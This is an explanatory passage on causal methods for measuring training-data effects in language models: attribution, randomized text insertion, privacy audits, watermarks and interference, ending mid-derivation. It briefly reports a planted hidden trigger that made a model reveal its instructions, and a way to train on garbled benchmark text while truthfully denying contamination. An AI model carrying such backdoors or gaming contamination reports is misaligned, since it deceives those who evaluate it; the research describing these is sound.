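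*MAGIC*, a method by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, predicts how training data affects a single model. Like an exact replay, it requires deterministic training. It works backward through every training step from one outcome, such as the loss on a test question. As *GUILD* (2026) describes, the algorithm saves occasional checkpoints and reruns the steps between them, because saving the model after every step would take too much storage.

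One backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and predicts the effect of every training text on one outcome. This is efficient for finding which of a million texts influenced one answer. For measuring how well a model memorized the diary page, a single exact replay of training without the page is better, because it takes less compute and needs no approximation. The backward pass doesn't help with many pages either, because each page's score is a separate outcome that needs its own pass.

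To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the predicted and actual losses. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation averaged 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the images and did no better than guessing on Gemma. The predicted losses were also close in value to the actual ones, which rank correlation does not measure. Agreement was lower when they removed 20% of the data, because the straight-line approximation gets worse as more examples are removed.

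*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, including Ilyas, 2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each share of data removed. For an image classifier, the correlation was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. The paper also tested combining several outcomes in each pass to save computation. With 100 passes for 500 outcomes and 1% removed, the correlation fell to 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model.

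These tests remove many examples at once. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested single examples by leaving one out of one training step and replaying the rest. They used an approximation to unrolled differentiation that takes less compute. Earlier versions treated every model as if it had been trained by plain gradient descent, although most are trained with AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step according to past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. The errors grew with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and with the number of steps after the omitted example.

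Long runs are therefore the hardest case. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter language model trained from scratch for 30,518 steps. As the calculation moved backward, its values grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and about 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which could easily be due to chance. For a larger model, predictions over stretches of 100 steps correlated with retraining at 0.86 to 0.99. The evidence for MAGIC is strong for short stretches of training and for fine-tuning, but not for a full pretraining run.

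MAGIC also requires training to be smooth: a slight change in the data weights must not make the calculated effects jump. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the calculation after a few hundred steps often solves this, but the method cannot measure the effect of data used before that point. The calculation also assumes that changing some of the data leaves later data unchanged, which is wrong for a system that shapes its own future data.

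Lee and colleagues found that even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When they changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new scores for the same blocks of text had rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 with the old ones. Patterns for whole categories of text were much more stable. In run after run, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

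## What does randomizing the training data make possible?

Retraining and influence functions start from an existing training set. A developer can instead build a randomized experiment into the training run by randomly choosing texts from a pool of similar ones, as in the earlier example of titles drawn from a hat. Random selection prevents selection bias, so the difference in average score between the chosen texts and those left out estimates the average effect of training on a text from the pool. One run is enough because the units are texts, whereas each unit in Feldman and Zhang's experiment was a model.

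Suppose the pool holds 2,000 diary pages, the developer draws half of them at random, and the log-probabilities within each half have a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then 30 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.3, so an average effect of 5 would be easy to detect. Like any randomized trial, the experiment cannot show the effect on a single page.

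Researchers can also randomize how many copies of each text go into the training data. Each text then has one potential outcome for every possible number of copies. Comparing groups of texts with different numbers of copies shows how the effect grows with repetition, as in a trial that tests several doses of a drug.

### Comparing texts or comparing models

Some experimenters also train a second model on the same data without the inserted texts. With invented average log-probabilities, the results for the diary pages might look like this:

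| Diary pages | Model with insertions | Model without insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn for training | −80 | −110 |
| Left out | −100 | −110 |

In the first model, the drawn pages score 20 higher than the pages left out. The drawn pages score 30 higher in the first model than in the second. Both numbers can be right because the comparisons use different controls. The first comparison gives the effect of training on a page when the model trains on the other drawn pages anyway. The second gives the effect of adding all 1,000 pages at once. The pages left out also score 10 higher in the first model than in the second, perhaps because the first model learned something about the writer's habits from the drawn pages.

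Comparing groups of pages within one model is less noisy than comparing two models, because both groups share the same starting parameters, data order and random variation in training. Two models may differ by 10 because of rounding errors alone. But some questions require a second model. If the inserted texts are arithmetic problems and the outcome is the model's general skill at arithmetic, each model has only one outcome, and there is nothing within the model to compare it with.

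### Hubble: from 0 to 256 copies

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained a family of open language models that allows both comparisons. The main experiment has eight models, one for each combination of size (1 or 8 billion parameters), amount of training data (100 or 500 billion tokens) and whether texts were inserted. The inserted texts imitate material that is problematic for models to memorize: book passages, biographies with personal details, chat logs, and questions from benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller collections.

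To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 documents from the web data that contained passages matching the insertions. Otherwise, a text assigned to zero copies might have appeared several times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not damage the models' general abilities.

Repetition had a large effect. The table gives the AUC for telling members from non-members by loss alone in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are the texts randomly assigned zero copies.

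| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A single copy can affect the loss even though guessing from the loss whether a passage was inserted is barely better than chance. If the losses in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.539 corresponds to a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations. This is far too small to classify a single passage, but with 1,000 passages in each group, the average shift would be about three standard errors from zero. Randomized insertion can therefore measure average effects that membership inference on single texts would miss.

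The number of copies needed for a visible effect also depends on which outcome is measured. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had significantly lower loss on Wikipedia passages after 4 copies, but its word-for-word recitation of them began to increase only at 16. On three benchmarks, a single copy of a question raised the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens.

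The second finding is that, on nearly all tasks, the same number of copies had a weaker effect on models trained on 500 billion tokens than on models trained on 100 billion. The researchers therefore advise developers to dilute sensitive data by training on more of everything else. This evidence is less direct than the evidence on repetition, because it compares models, with a single run for each combination. The larger training set also reduced the insertions' share of the data, spread the copies further apart and lengthened the training, and the comparison does not separate these causes. It is still a good guide to what happens when a developer trains for longer on more data. Larger models, by contrast, memorized texts after fewer copies.

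To study timing, the team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the tests found no memorization in the final model. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than it did when the same texts were spread over the whole run. The copies were packed equally close together in both quarters, so the difference between the two must come from timing. The researchers recommend placing sensitive data early, but caution that their tests set only a lower limit on what a model has memorized, so a text that seems forgotten may still be recoverable by other means.

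With so many insertions in one run, one kind of text might affect the results for another. To check this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained three more models, each containing only the copyright, the privacy or the benchmark texts. Each one matched the full model on its own kind of text. This suggests that the kinds did not affect one another on average, but it does not rule out influences within a kind. In fact, the models with insertions did worse than the models without them on WinoGrande questions (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) that had been randomly left out of the insertions. Only a comparison between models could reveal this, because within one model the insertions influence every WinoGrande question.

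### Ten experiments in one run

If different kinds of text barely interfere with one another, unrelated research projects can share a training run. Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk tried this in *Train Once, Answer All* by retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens, 1.8% of which were changed for ten experiments. Their baseline was AI2's own model, which started from the same parameters and was trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the experimental changes. AI2 had trained its model for much longer, so they took its checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it for the same final 10,000 steps as their own.

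One experiment studied contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions and answers into training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk held out 10,000 questions and inserted the others into the training data with their correct answers, each 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. Overfitting, measured as how much more accurate the model was on inserted questions than on the held-out questions, was about 1 percentage point for the 8,000 questions inserted 4 times and 19 points for the 2,000 inserted 144 times. The 19-point difference is far too large to be chance, but the 1-point difference is weak evidence of an effect because its standard error is about 0.75 points, given an accuracy of about 55% on the held-out questions.

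Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another set of questions only during an early part of the run, and most of the effect had faded by the end. It remained statistically significant for the questions with 144 copies and for those with the fewest copies, but not for the groups in between. Repetition is unlikely to produce such a pattern, and they suspect that the groups of questions differed from the start. A baseline model that trained on none of the insertions can help check this. If it also does better on one group than on another, the insertions cannot be the reason for its difference in performance.

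Other experiments relied entirely on comparing models. Training on half a million synthetic math problems, 0.09% of the training data, raised accuracy on new five-step problems from 5.8% to 51.5%. A gap this large is convincing without randomization, given how similar the two models were otherwise. Their losses on text that neither had trained on were 2.6100 and 2.6088, and their accuracies on the held-out benchmark questions were 55.15% and 55.51%.

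Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate training runs, and all five reproduced the main findings. For example, the model memorized rare tokens more easily than random ones. After the experimenters planted a hidden trigger in the training data, the model revealed its instructions much more often when the trigger appeared. When they repeated the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model completed more than 60% of the sequences whose exact copies had been removed, compared with about 40% in the original. This is evidence that the experiments did not severely distort one another's results. But the experimenters were trying to reproduce each finding in a newer model, not to match the size of the original effect, so a moderate distortion could have gone unnoticed.

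Bordt and Pawelczyk also tested for interactions directly. They call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whether or not the others are in the run. Checking this fully would take a training run for every combination of experiments. Instead, they use continual pretraining dependence testing. They train an existing checkpoint for a few steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the mix, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each of the other experiments, and finally insert the data from all of them together.

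They first checked whether the test could detect interactions by applying it to benchmarks, some of which contain similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments. However, the test does not suit the experiment on removed sequences, and because it uses only a few steps of training, it could miss interactions that build up slowly over a full run.

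### Coin flips as a privacy audit

Researchers on privacy had been randomizing within a single run since before these experiments. Their starting point was differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. For any set of possible results,

P(result with the data) ≤ e^ε · P(result without the data) + δ

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A small ε means strong privacy. If ε is 1, and δ is small enough to ignore, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting each example's influence on the updates and adding random noise.

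A proof gives an upper limit for ε, but a mistake in the proof or the code can make that limit wrong. Auditors look for evidence that ε is at least a certain size. Audits used to require hundreds of training runs, some with a particular example and some without it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reduced this to one. The auditor prepares many examples, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it. After training, the auditor uses the model to guess which canaries were in the data, and may skip the uncertain ones.

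If the guarantee holds, the probability that each guess is right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), again ignoring δ. This is 73% when ε is 1. Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 80 are right. An 80% success rate corresponds to an ε of ln(80/20), or about 1.4, and the 95% lower confidence bound, which allows for lucky guesses, is about 0.96. If the developer had a proof that ε was at most 0.5, the proof or the program must contain an error.

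Steinke and colleagues audited image classifiers with 5,000 canaries. When the auditor could observe every training step and insert artificial updates, they found lower limits of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for models whose proven upper limits were 1, 2, 4 and 8. The results were weaker when the auditor could only add images and examine the finished model.

Later work showed that part of this gap comes from the method itself. Differential privacy protects the most exposed person in the worst possible outcome, whereas a one-run audit needs many correct guesses from whatever outcome occurs. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) illustrates the difference with deliberately bad programs. One picks a person at random and publishes their record. That person gets no privacy, but the auditor learns nothing about anyone else and can only guess at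 the other coin flips. Another publishes the entire dataset with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise publishes nothing, so a single run will look harmless 99 times out of 100. The third limit is that canaries can obscure one another's effects, which the next section covers. A low result from a one-run audit is therefore poor evidence of privacy, although a high result is strong evidence of a leak.

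*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant by Mahloujifar and colleagues that gives better estimates. The auditor groups the canaries into small sets, draws one from each set for training, and later guesses which one was drawn.

### A lottery held by the publisher

People without access to the training run can also draw one item at random from a set. A publisher can prepare several versions of a text, release one at random and keep the others secret. A model that has not trained on the released version would not systematically predict it better than the secret ones, so a model's scores on the secret versions can be used to estimate what it would have scored on the released version without training on it.

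*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) tests a simple form of this. The publisher draws a random string of characters and adds it to every document in a collection, possibly hidden in the web page's code. Later, the publisher measures a model's loss on that string and on many unreleased random strings. Suppose the released string has the third-lowest loss of 1,000 strings. If the model had never trained on it, the chance of its ranking among the lowest three, called the p-value, would be 3 in 1,000. A publisher who announces a detection only when the p-value is below 1% will wrongly flag at most 1% of the models that never trained on the string. This holds however the model works, because the publisher drew the string at random.

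The draw must also affect the model only through training on the released string, which randomization alone does not guarantee. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends strings that carry no useful information and that people are unlikely to read, so that the choice of string does not change what others publish on the web. Even then, detecting training on the string does not show where the developer got the text, because another website may have copied the page and its string.

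The guarantee covers false accusations but not missed detections. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, Wei, Wang and Jia found that the signal grew with the number of marked documents but gained little beyond 200. Longer strings also helped, because the losses on the unreleased strings then varied less. They also tested BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes (random-looking strings that computers generate from files) that already appeared in its training data. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. A person with one diary page could not repeat a string across that many pages, as a news site easily could. Developers might also filter out such strings, although the researchers thought this unlikely because the datasets are so large.

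Rephrasing avoids conspicuous strings. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) had a language model rewrite each text several times, each time with a different watermark (a hidden statistical preference for certain words, set by a secret key). They published one version of each text and kept the others private. Then they compared a model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) on each published version with its average perplexity on the private versions of the same text.

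It matters that a language model wrote all the versions. An earlier method compared original texts with machine-written rephrasings, but models tend to find machine-written text easier to predict whether or not they have trained on it. On four of five benchmarks, even a simple word-counting program could tell the originals from the rephrasings fairly well, though it could not tell apart rephrasings with different watermarks.

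Rastogi and colleagues inserted one copy of each of four rephrased benchmarks into a training set of 6.7 billion tokens and continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on it. Their test detected all four, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.0000066, although membership inference on single questions did no better than chance. As in Hubble, the test worked because many tiny shifts add up. But Hubble's results on dilution suggest that the same texts would leave a weaker trace among the trillions of tokens in a commercial training set.

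The researchers also checked for false alarms by running the test on six datasets with a model that had not trained on them, and on six sets of held-out texts with a model that had trained on other texts from the same sources. The twelve p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twelve runs are too few to confirm a false alarm rate of 5%, since a test with a true rate of 20% would give no false alarms in twelve runs about 7% of the time. Checks on models of other sizes and families also produced no false alarms.

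These checks are more important here than for random strings because the researchers chose the published version of each benchmark with a single random draw. With nine private versions, for example, the published one would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking first by luck. The much smaller p-values come from counting every question as separate evidence, which would be wrong if the model happened to favor the published version's watermark in general. The model showed no significant preference for the same public watermarks in held-out texts. A publisher could avoid the problem by drawing a version separately for each document, so that the random draws themselves justified the small p-value.

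Rephrasing also changes what the comparison measures. Training on the published version probably makes the private ones easier to predict too, since they share its content. The difference in perplexity therefore reflects memorization of the exact wording and understates the total effect of training on the text. The Hubble experiment similarly randomized which of two paraphrases of a sentence went into the training data. The models began to favor the inserted wording after as few as four copies.

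Both publisher tests require the probabilities a model assigns to chosen texts, which the companies that run commercial models may not disclose. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the model's answers. The publisher adds ordinary-looking prose about something invented, then asks the model questions about it and checks whether the model picks the published details more often than other invented ones. Unlike a random string, this mark does not have to be repeated word for word, and the paper reports that it remained detectable after the model was further trained to follow instructions.

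## What happens when training texts influence one another's effects?

Choosing texts at random prevents selection bias, but it does not stop one text from changing the model's score on another. Every training text adjusts the same parameters, and those parameters determine the score of every text, including those left out of training. A trained model therefore never strictly satisfies SUTVA, which requires, among other things, that a text's outcome depend only on its own treatment. The influence may be negligible between two unrelated pages, but it can be very large when one nearly copies the other.

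Interference also occurs in vaccine trials, where researchers can sometimes map who has contact with whom. Most statistical methods for interference rely on such a map and work best when each person has few contacts. In training, any text can change the effect of any other, and researchers can't observe which texts do.

### One outcome for every training set

To allow for interference, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, write the potential outcome of text i as a function of the whole list of inclusions:

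Yᵢ(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Here n is the number of texts the developer may include or omit, and each a is 1 for an included text and 0 for an omitted one. With 1,000 texts, each text has more than 10³⁰⁰ potential outcomes.

Suppose the developer flips a coin for each text to decide whether to include it. To recover two outcomes per text, Even and colleagues vary only whether text i is included and keep the coin-flip results for all the other texts. Yᵢ(1) is the score with text i, and Yᵢ(0) is the score without it. The average effect is the mean of Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) over the texts, the coin flips and the randomness of training.

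This average is well defined, but it depends on which other texts were in the pool and how likely the developer was to include each one. Two experiments on the same text can therefore have different correct answers.

### Two copies of one passage

Suppose two websites carry nearly the same passage, and a model's chance of completing it depends on how many of the copies were in the training data:

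| Copies in the training data | Chance of completing the passage |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| One | 0.85 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

If the developer trained on both copies, removing one lowers the chance by only 0.05, so each website's owner could correctly say that their own copy made almost no difference. But removing both lowers the chance by 0.80. The two separate effects add up to only 0.10. They leave out the other 0.70 because when one copy is removed, the other still produces most of the effect.

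The average effect of one copy depends on how often the other is present. If the other copy is in the training data with probability q, the average is

(1 − q)·0.75 + q·0.05 = 0.75 − 0.70q

The experiments described earlier correspond to different values of q:

| Design | q | Average effect of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarters of the data (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| A coin flip for each text | 0.50 | 0.40 |
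| Random 70% subsets (Feldman and Zhang) | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Removing one text and keeping all others (Feldman) | 1 | 0.05 |

Each of the four values is correct for its own question, but a privacy officer can learn how much the model's knowledge of the passage depends on the training data only from the effect of removing both copies.

Interference can also make the separate effects of two texts add up to more than their joint effect. If one page contains a coded message and another contains the key, a model might need both to complete the decoded text. Removing either page then has the same effect as removing both, so the two separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

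### The same pattern in a language model

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, created near-copies of texts and measured how these affected memorization. They used 1,500 short texts, each a question with its answer. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 formed 100 families of five. Each family had an original and four near-copies, each made by replacing one token of the answer with a random one.

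Meeus and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo 1,000 times, including each text with probability one half. As in Feldman and Zhang's experiment, they reused the same models for every text. They estimated how training on each text changed the loss on every text, which gave 1,500 × 1,500, or 2.25 million, effects. A text's effect on itself measures memorization, and its effects on other texts measure interference.

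| Average | Unique texts | Texts with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in a text's loss from training on it | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the original (BLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest effect on the text divided by the second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Texts with near-copies scored about a third as high as unique texts on the causal measure of memorization, even though the models reproduced their answers much more closely when given the question. The scores were low because most models in the control group had seen almost the same text. Coin flips decided which texts each model trained on, so a model that missed one member of a family had a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of training on at least one of the other four.

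One text's influence on another was sometimes as large as a text's influence on itself. Some texts reduced the loss on another text by about 2, while others increased it. The most extreme of the 2.25 million estimates are probably partly due to chance, but the difference between the two columns is based on averages over hundreds of texts.

The experimenters made these near-copies themselves, so they also looked for natural ones among 20,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. They trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets and searched for images on which two training images had almost equal effects. In the clearest case, training on an image had an effect of 0.6680 on the model's prediction for that image, and training on a near-duplicate had an effect of 0.6681.

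Repeated material also seems to affect which texts a model memorizes. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares memorized sequences with others that the model had learned in a similar way before memorization. In one group of mathematical web texts, the median overlap with the rest of the fine-tuning data, counted in shared runs of eight tokens, was about 4,700 for memorized sequences and 35 for the others. However, nobody randomized the overlap, and formulaic texts may be both more repetitive and easier to memorize.

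### What "not trained on it" leaves in the data

Near-copies also make it harder to claim that a model has not trained on a text. Liu and colleagues took sequences that a model could complete, deleted all exact copies from the training data, and trained a new model, which still completed up to about 40% of them. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated this with 1,000 sequences, and their model completed 74.4%. They had checked that the data for their other nine experiments did not reintroduce any deleted sequence.

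The higher figure depends heavily on which sequences the researchers selected, and many of theirs were software licenses and other boilerplate, so it does not show that their model was better at completing unseen text in general. Liu and colleagues list sequences that show how such text can remain in the data after a deletion. Two come from the same genealogy website and share a passage that differs only in the surname, Newland in one and Mienert-barth in the other. Deleting the Newland text leaves the template in the data, and the prompt supplies the surname.

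A definition of "not trained on it" therefore has to specify what other text to remove. Deleting exact copies removed about 0.05% of the tokens in Liu and colleagues' training data. The five-token filter described earlier, which cut completions to about 1%, removed about 31%. The stricter rule comes closer to removing what the model could have learned about the targets, but it also removes a great deal of unrelated text, so the comparison measures the effect of training without nearly a third of the data.

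Even a strict rule can miss information about a text. Liu and colleagues took passages too recent to be in a model's training data and generated up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After being fine-tuned on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original passage word for word. A developer could use this method to train a model on benchmark questions while truthfully reporting that no long sequence from the benchmark was in the data.

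These results also show a limit of machine unlearning, the removal of chosen data's influence from a trained model. Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparing the result with a model retrained from scratch without the data. Liu and colleagues retrained models this way, and the models still produced some of the deleted text. Someone who wants to stop a model from producing a text may also need to block that text in the output.

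As one remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest treating a group of similar sequences as a single unit of data. If the two websites' copies count as one unit, the effect is 0.80, and the influence of one copy on the other no longer biases the estimate. However, grouping leaves fewer units, and researchers must decide how similar two texts must be to belong together.

Experimenters who can choose their texts can solve this more easily by using invented documents that exist nowhere else, as *FictionalQA* (2025) does. Models trained on some of these documents soon memorized them but completed almost none of the held-out ones at any point in training. For such texts, the rule used to define "not trained on it" hardly matters.

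### When a single run is still enough

In experiments such as Hubble, one model scores all the texts, both those included in training and those left out. Even and colleagues describe this as a randomized trial with interference. Because texts are included at random, the difference between the two groups' mean scores still equals the average effect when averaged over many repetitions of the experiment. But a developer who runs the experiment once needs that one difference to be close to the average effect, and adding more texts might not bring it closer.

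Suppose one text determines whether a model memorizes anything. With that text in the training data, other trained texts score 0.2 higher than untrained ones. Without it, the two groups score the same. If we include that text based on a coin flip, the average effect is about 0.1. But any single run will show a difference of about 0.2 or about 0, even with a million texts in each group.

Even and colleagues prove that a single run is enough if no text has that much power. Their theorem has two stability conditions:

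- Replacing one training text changes the model's expected loss on a new text by at most α.
- Replacing one training text changes the model's loss on any other training text by at most β.

The outcome is the negative of the loss, scaled so that all values lie within a range of width 1. With high probability, the error of the estimated average effect is then at most of the order of

√(t/n) + √(n·t·α²) + √(n·t·β²)

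The number t sets the confidence level, and the probability of a larger error shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ. The first term is ordinary chance error, which falls as the number of test texts grows. The other two terms grow with n, because each additional text is randomly included or left out, which can shift the shared model.

Suppose there are 1,000 test texts among a million training texts. Setting t to 1 and ignoring constant factors, the first term is √(1/1,000), or about 0.032. In favorable cases α is about one divided by the size of the training set, here 0.000001, which makes the second term about 0.00003. The third term is about 32 times β:

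| β | Third term | Compared with the chance error of 0.032 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.00003 | Negligible |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | Equal |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | So large that the guarantee is empty |

If β does not shrink, adding test texts eventually weakens the guarantee. The sum of the first and third terms is smallest when n is 1/β, so with a β of 0.01, the best number of test texts would be 100.

Large language models probably do not meet these conditions. The proof for α works for some simple models with a bowl-shaped loss, but large networks do not have such a loss, and Even and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail for them. An older result covers networks trained by plain stochastic gradient descent if the loss is smooth enough and training stops early, but developers usually train language models with AdamW.

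The condition on β holds if the model fits every training text almost perfectly, because the losses are then all near zero and have little room to change. A network trained for many passes over a small dataset may come close to such a fit, but a language model trained on most of its texts only once does not, since ordinary prose stays partly unpredictable.

In the example of the two websites, replacing one copy lowers the other's chance of completion from 0.90 to 0.85, so β is at least 0.05, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative. But β describes the worst case. If the 1,000 test texts include only one such pair, it has little effect on an average over hundreds of texts, so the actual error may be far smaller than the bound.

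The direct evidence is limited. When Even and colleagues simulated linear regressions that satisfied both conditions, one run gave nearly the same results as many. Their experiments on language models addressed the different problem of groups that differ from the start. The interaction checks in Hubble and in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run found little influence between different kinds of text, but they may miss influence between near-copies, which are usually of the same kind. The safest course is to remove near-copies from both the pool and the rest of the training data before drawing any texts.

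An experiment may precisely estimate a different effect from the one we want. If the pool consisted entirely of near-copy pairs like the one above, the mean in a coin-flip experiment would be 0.875 for trained texts and 0.475 for the others. The difference of 0.40 is exactly the average effect under coin flips, but only half the effect of removing both texts in a pair.

### When early data change later data

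Some systems choose or generate their training data as they learn, so a text can also affect which texts come later. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, an algorithm measured every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned certain invented facts, then adjusted how often they would appear in the upcoming data. If someone had deleted an early text about one of these facts, the algorithm could have made up for it by adding more texts about that fact.

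A comparison that keeps the later data unchanged measures what *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* calls the replay effect. One that lets the altered learner collect new data measures the interventional effect. The two effects are the same when the training set is fixed, but they can have opposite signs in an adaptive system.

Suppose a program recommends articles and learns from readers' clicks. It shows a sports article, nobody clicks, and it trains on this record. The lack of clicks was bad luck, so with all later records held fixed, training on this one lowers the program's final click rate by 2 percentage points. This is the replay effect. But the record also prompts the program to try science articles, which raises its chance of discovering that readers love them from 50% to 90%. If the discovery adds 20 points to the click rate, the change in later data adds 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.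 The interventional effect, which includes this change, is therefore +6 points. The paper proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even when a learner makes only two choices between two options.

More replays cannot solve the problem, because no record of the original run shows how the environment would have responded to an altered learner. The paper constructs environments that all produce any given sequence of later data with the same probability under the original learner. Replaying that sequence with the altered learner also gives the same result for every environment. The interventional effects still differ, because the environments would respond differently to the altered learner.

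A researcher can recover the effect if the program influences later data only through its own choices and the probability of each choice is known. Suppose the original program would show a science article with probability 0.6 and the altered one with probability 0.3. The researcher can then give half as much weight to recorded sequences that begin with a science article. The original program must have had some chance of producing every sequence the altered one could, which is a form of overlap. The method fails if the program's state also changes who visits the site in ways the researcher does not know.

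Replay is a good approximation when each update is small. If the learner also keeps some minimum probability of making each choice, the gap between the two effects shrinks at least as fast as the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the limit on the gap to about a quarter. An experiment can also let the altered learner affect the data for a limited number of rounds, then return the data-collection process to its original behavior. The error depends on how much the learner's influence on later data would have changed the result.

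These are mathematical results about simplified learners, and the paper does not measure the gap in a large language model. The distinction matters for reinforcement learning but not for pretraining on a fixed collection of texts. In reinforcement learning, a language model trains on answers it generated itself, so changing one early answer can change all the later ones.

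## Can an ordinary training run supply its own control group?

Developers trained most existing models without inserting texts at random, but an ordinary training run usually includes some randomness anyway. Developers shuffle the texts, so whether a model trains on a given page at step 900 or step 90,000 is random. They also hold some texts out. If they publish the data order and a series of checkpoints, anyone can score trained and held-out texts at each stage of the run, and may be able to estimate the effect of training without training another model.

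Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a set of 16 language models for research of this kind. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The developers trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and published the exact order of the data.

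Lesci and colleagues used these records to estimate the batch-level effect defined earlier, which is how much training one particular model on the texts used at step g changed its average score on those texts.

### Trained texts minus held-out texts

The simplest approach is to score both groups at one checkpoint and subtract. Let Ȳ_c(g) be the average score, at checkpoint c, of the texts the model trained on at step g, and let Ȳ_c(∞) be the average score of the held-out texts. The difference estimator is

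Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_c(∞)

The average score of the held-out texts estimates what the trained texts would have scored on average if the model had not trained on them. Lesci and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased if both groups are drawn at random from the same distribution.

Suppose that at checkpoint c the trained batch has an average log-probability of −2.60 per token and the held-out texts have −2.70, so the difference estimator gives 0.10. Suppose also that at the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch, the batch scored −3.00 and the held-out texts −2.90. The batch was therefore harder to predict by 0.10 per token before the model trained on it, and the difference estimator does not account for this.

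A gap at the start can arise by chance when the batch is small, or because the groups come from different distributions. For example, developers may remove near-duplicates from the training texts but not from the held-out ones, or deliberately hold out difficult texts.

### Subtracting the change over time

Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, uses the earlier checkpoint to deal with the gap. It compares how much the two groups changed over the same period:

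| Average log-probability per token | Before training on the batch | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained batch | −3.00 | −2.60 | 0.40 |
| Held-out texts | −2.90 | −2.70 | 0.20 |
| Trained batch if the model had not trained on it (never observed) | −3.00 | −2.80 | 0.20 |

The model improved by 0.20 on the held-out texts, which it never trained on, because it was learning from everything else. If the batch would have improved by the same amount without being trained on, it would have reached −2.80. It actually reached −2.60, so the estimated effect of training on it is 0.20, twice the simple difference.

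The algebra shows where the unobservable number goes. Let b be the last checkpoint before step g. The effect on the batch is

E[Y_c(g) | G = g] − E[Y_c(∞) | G = g]

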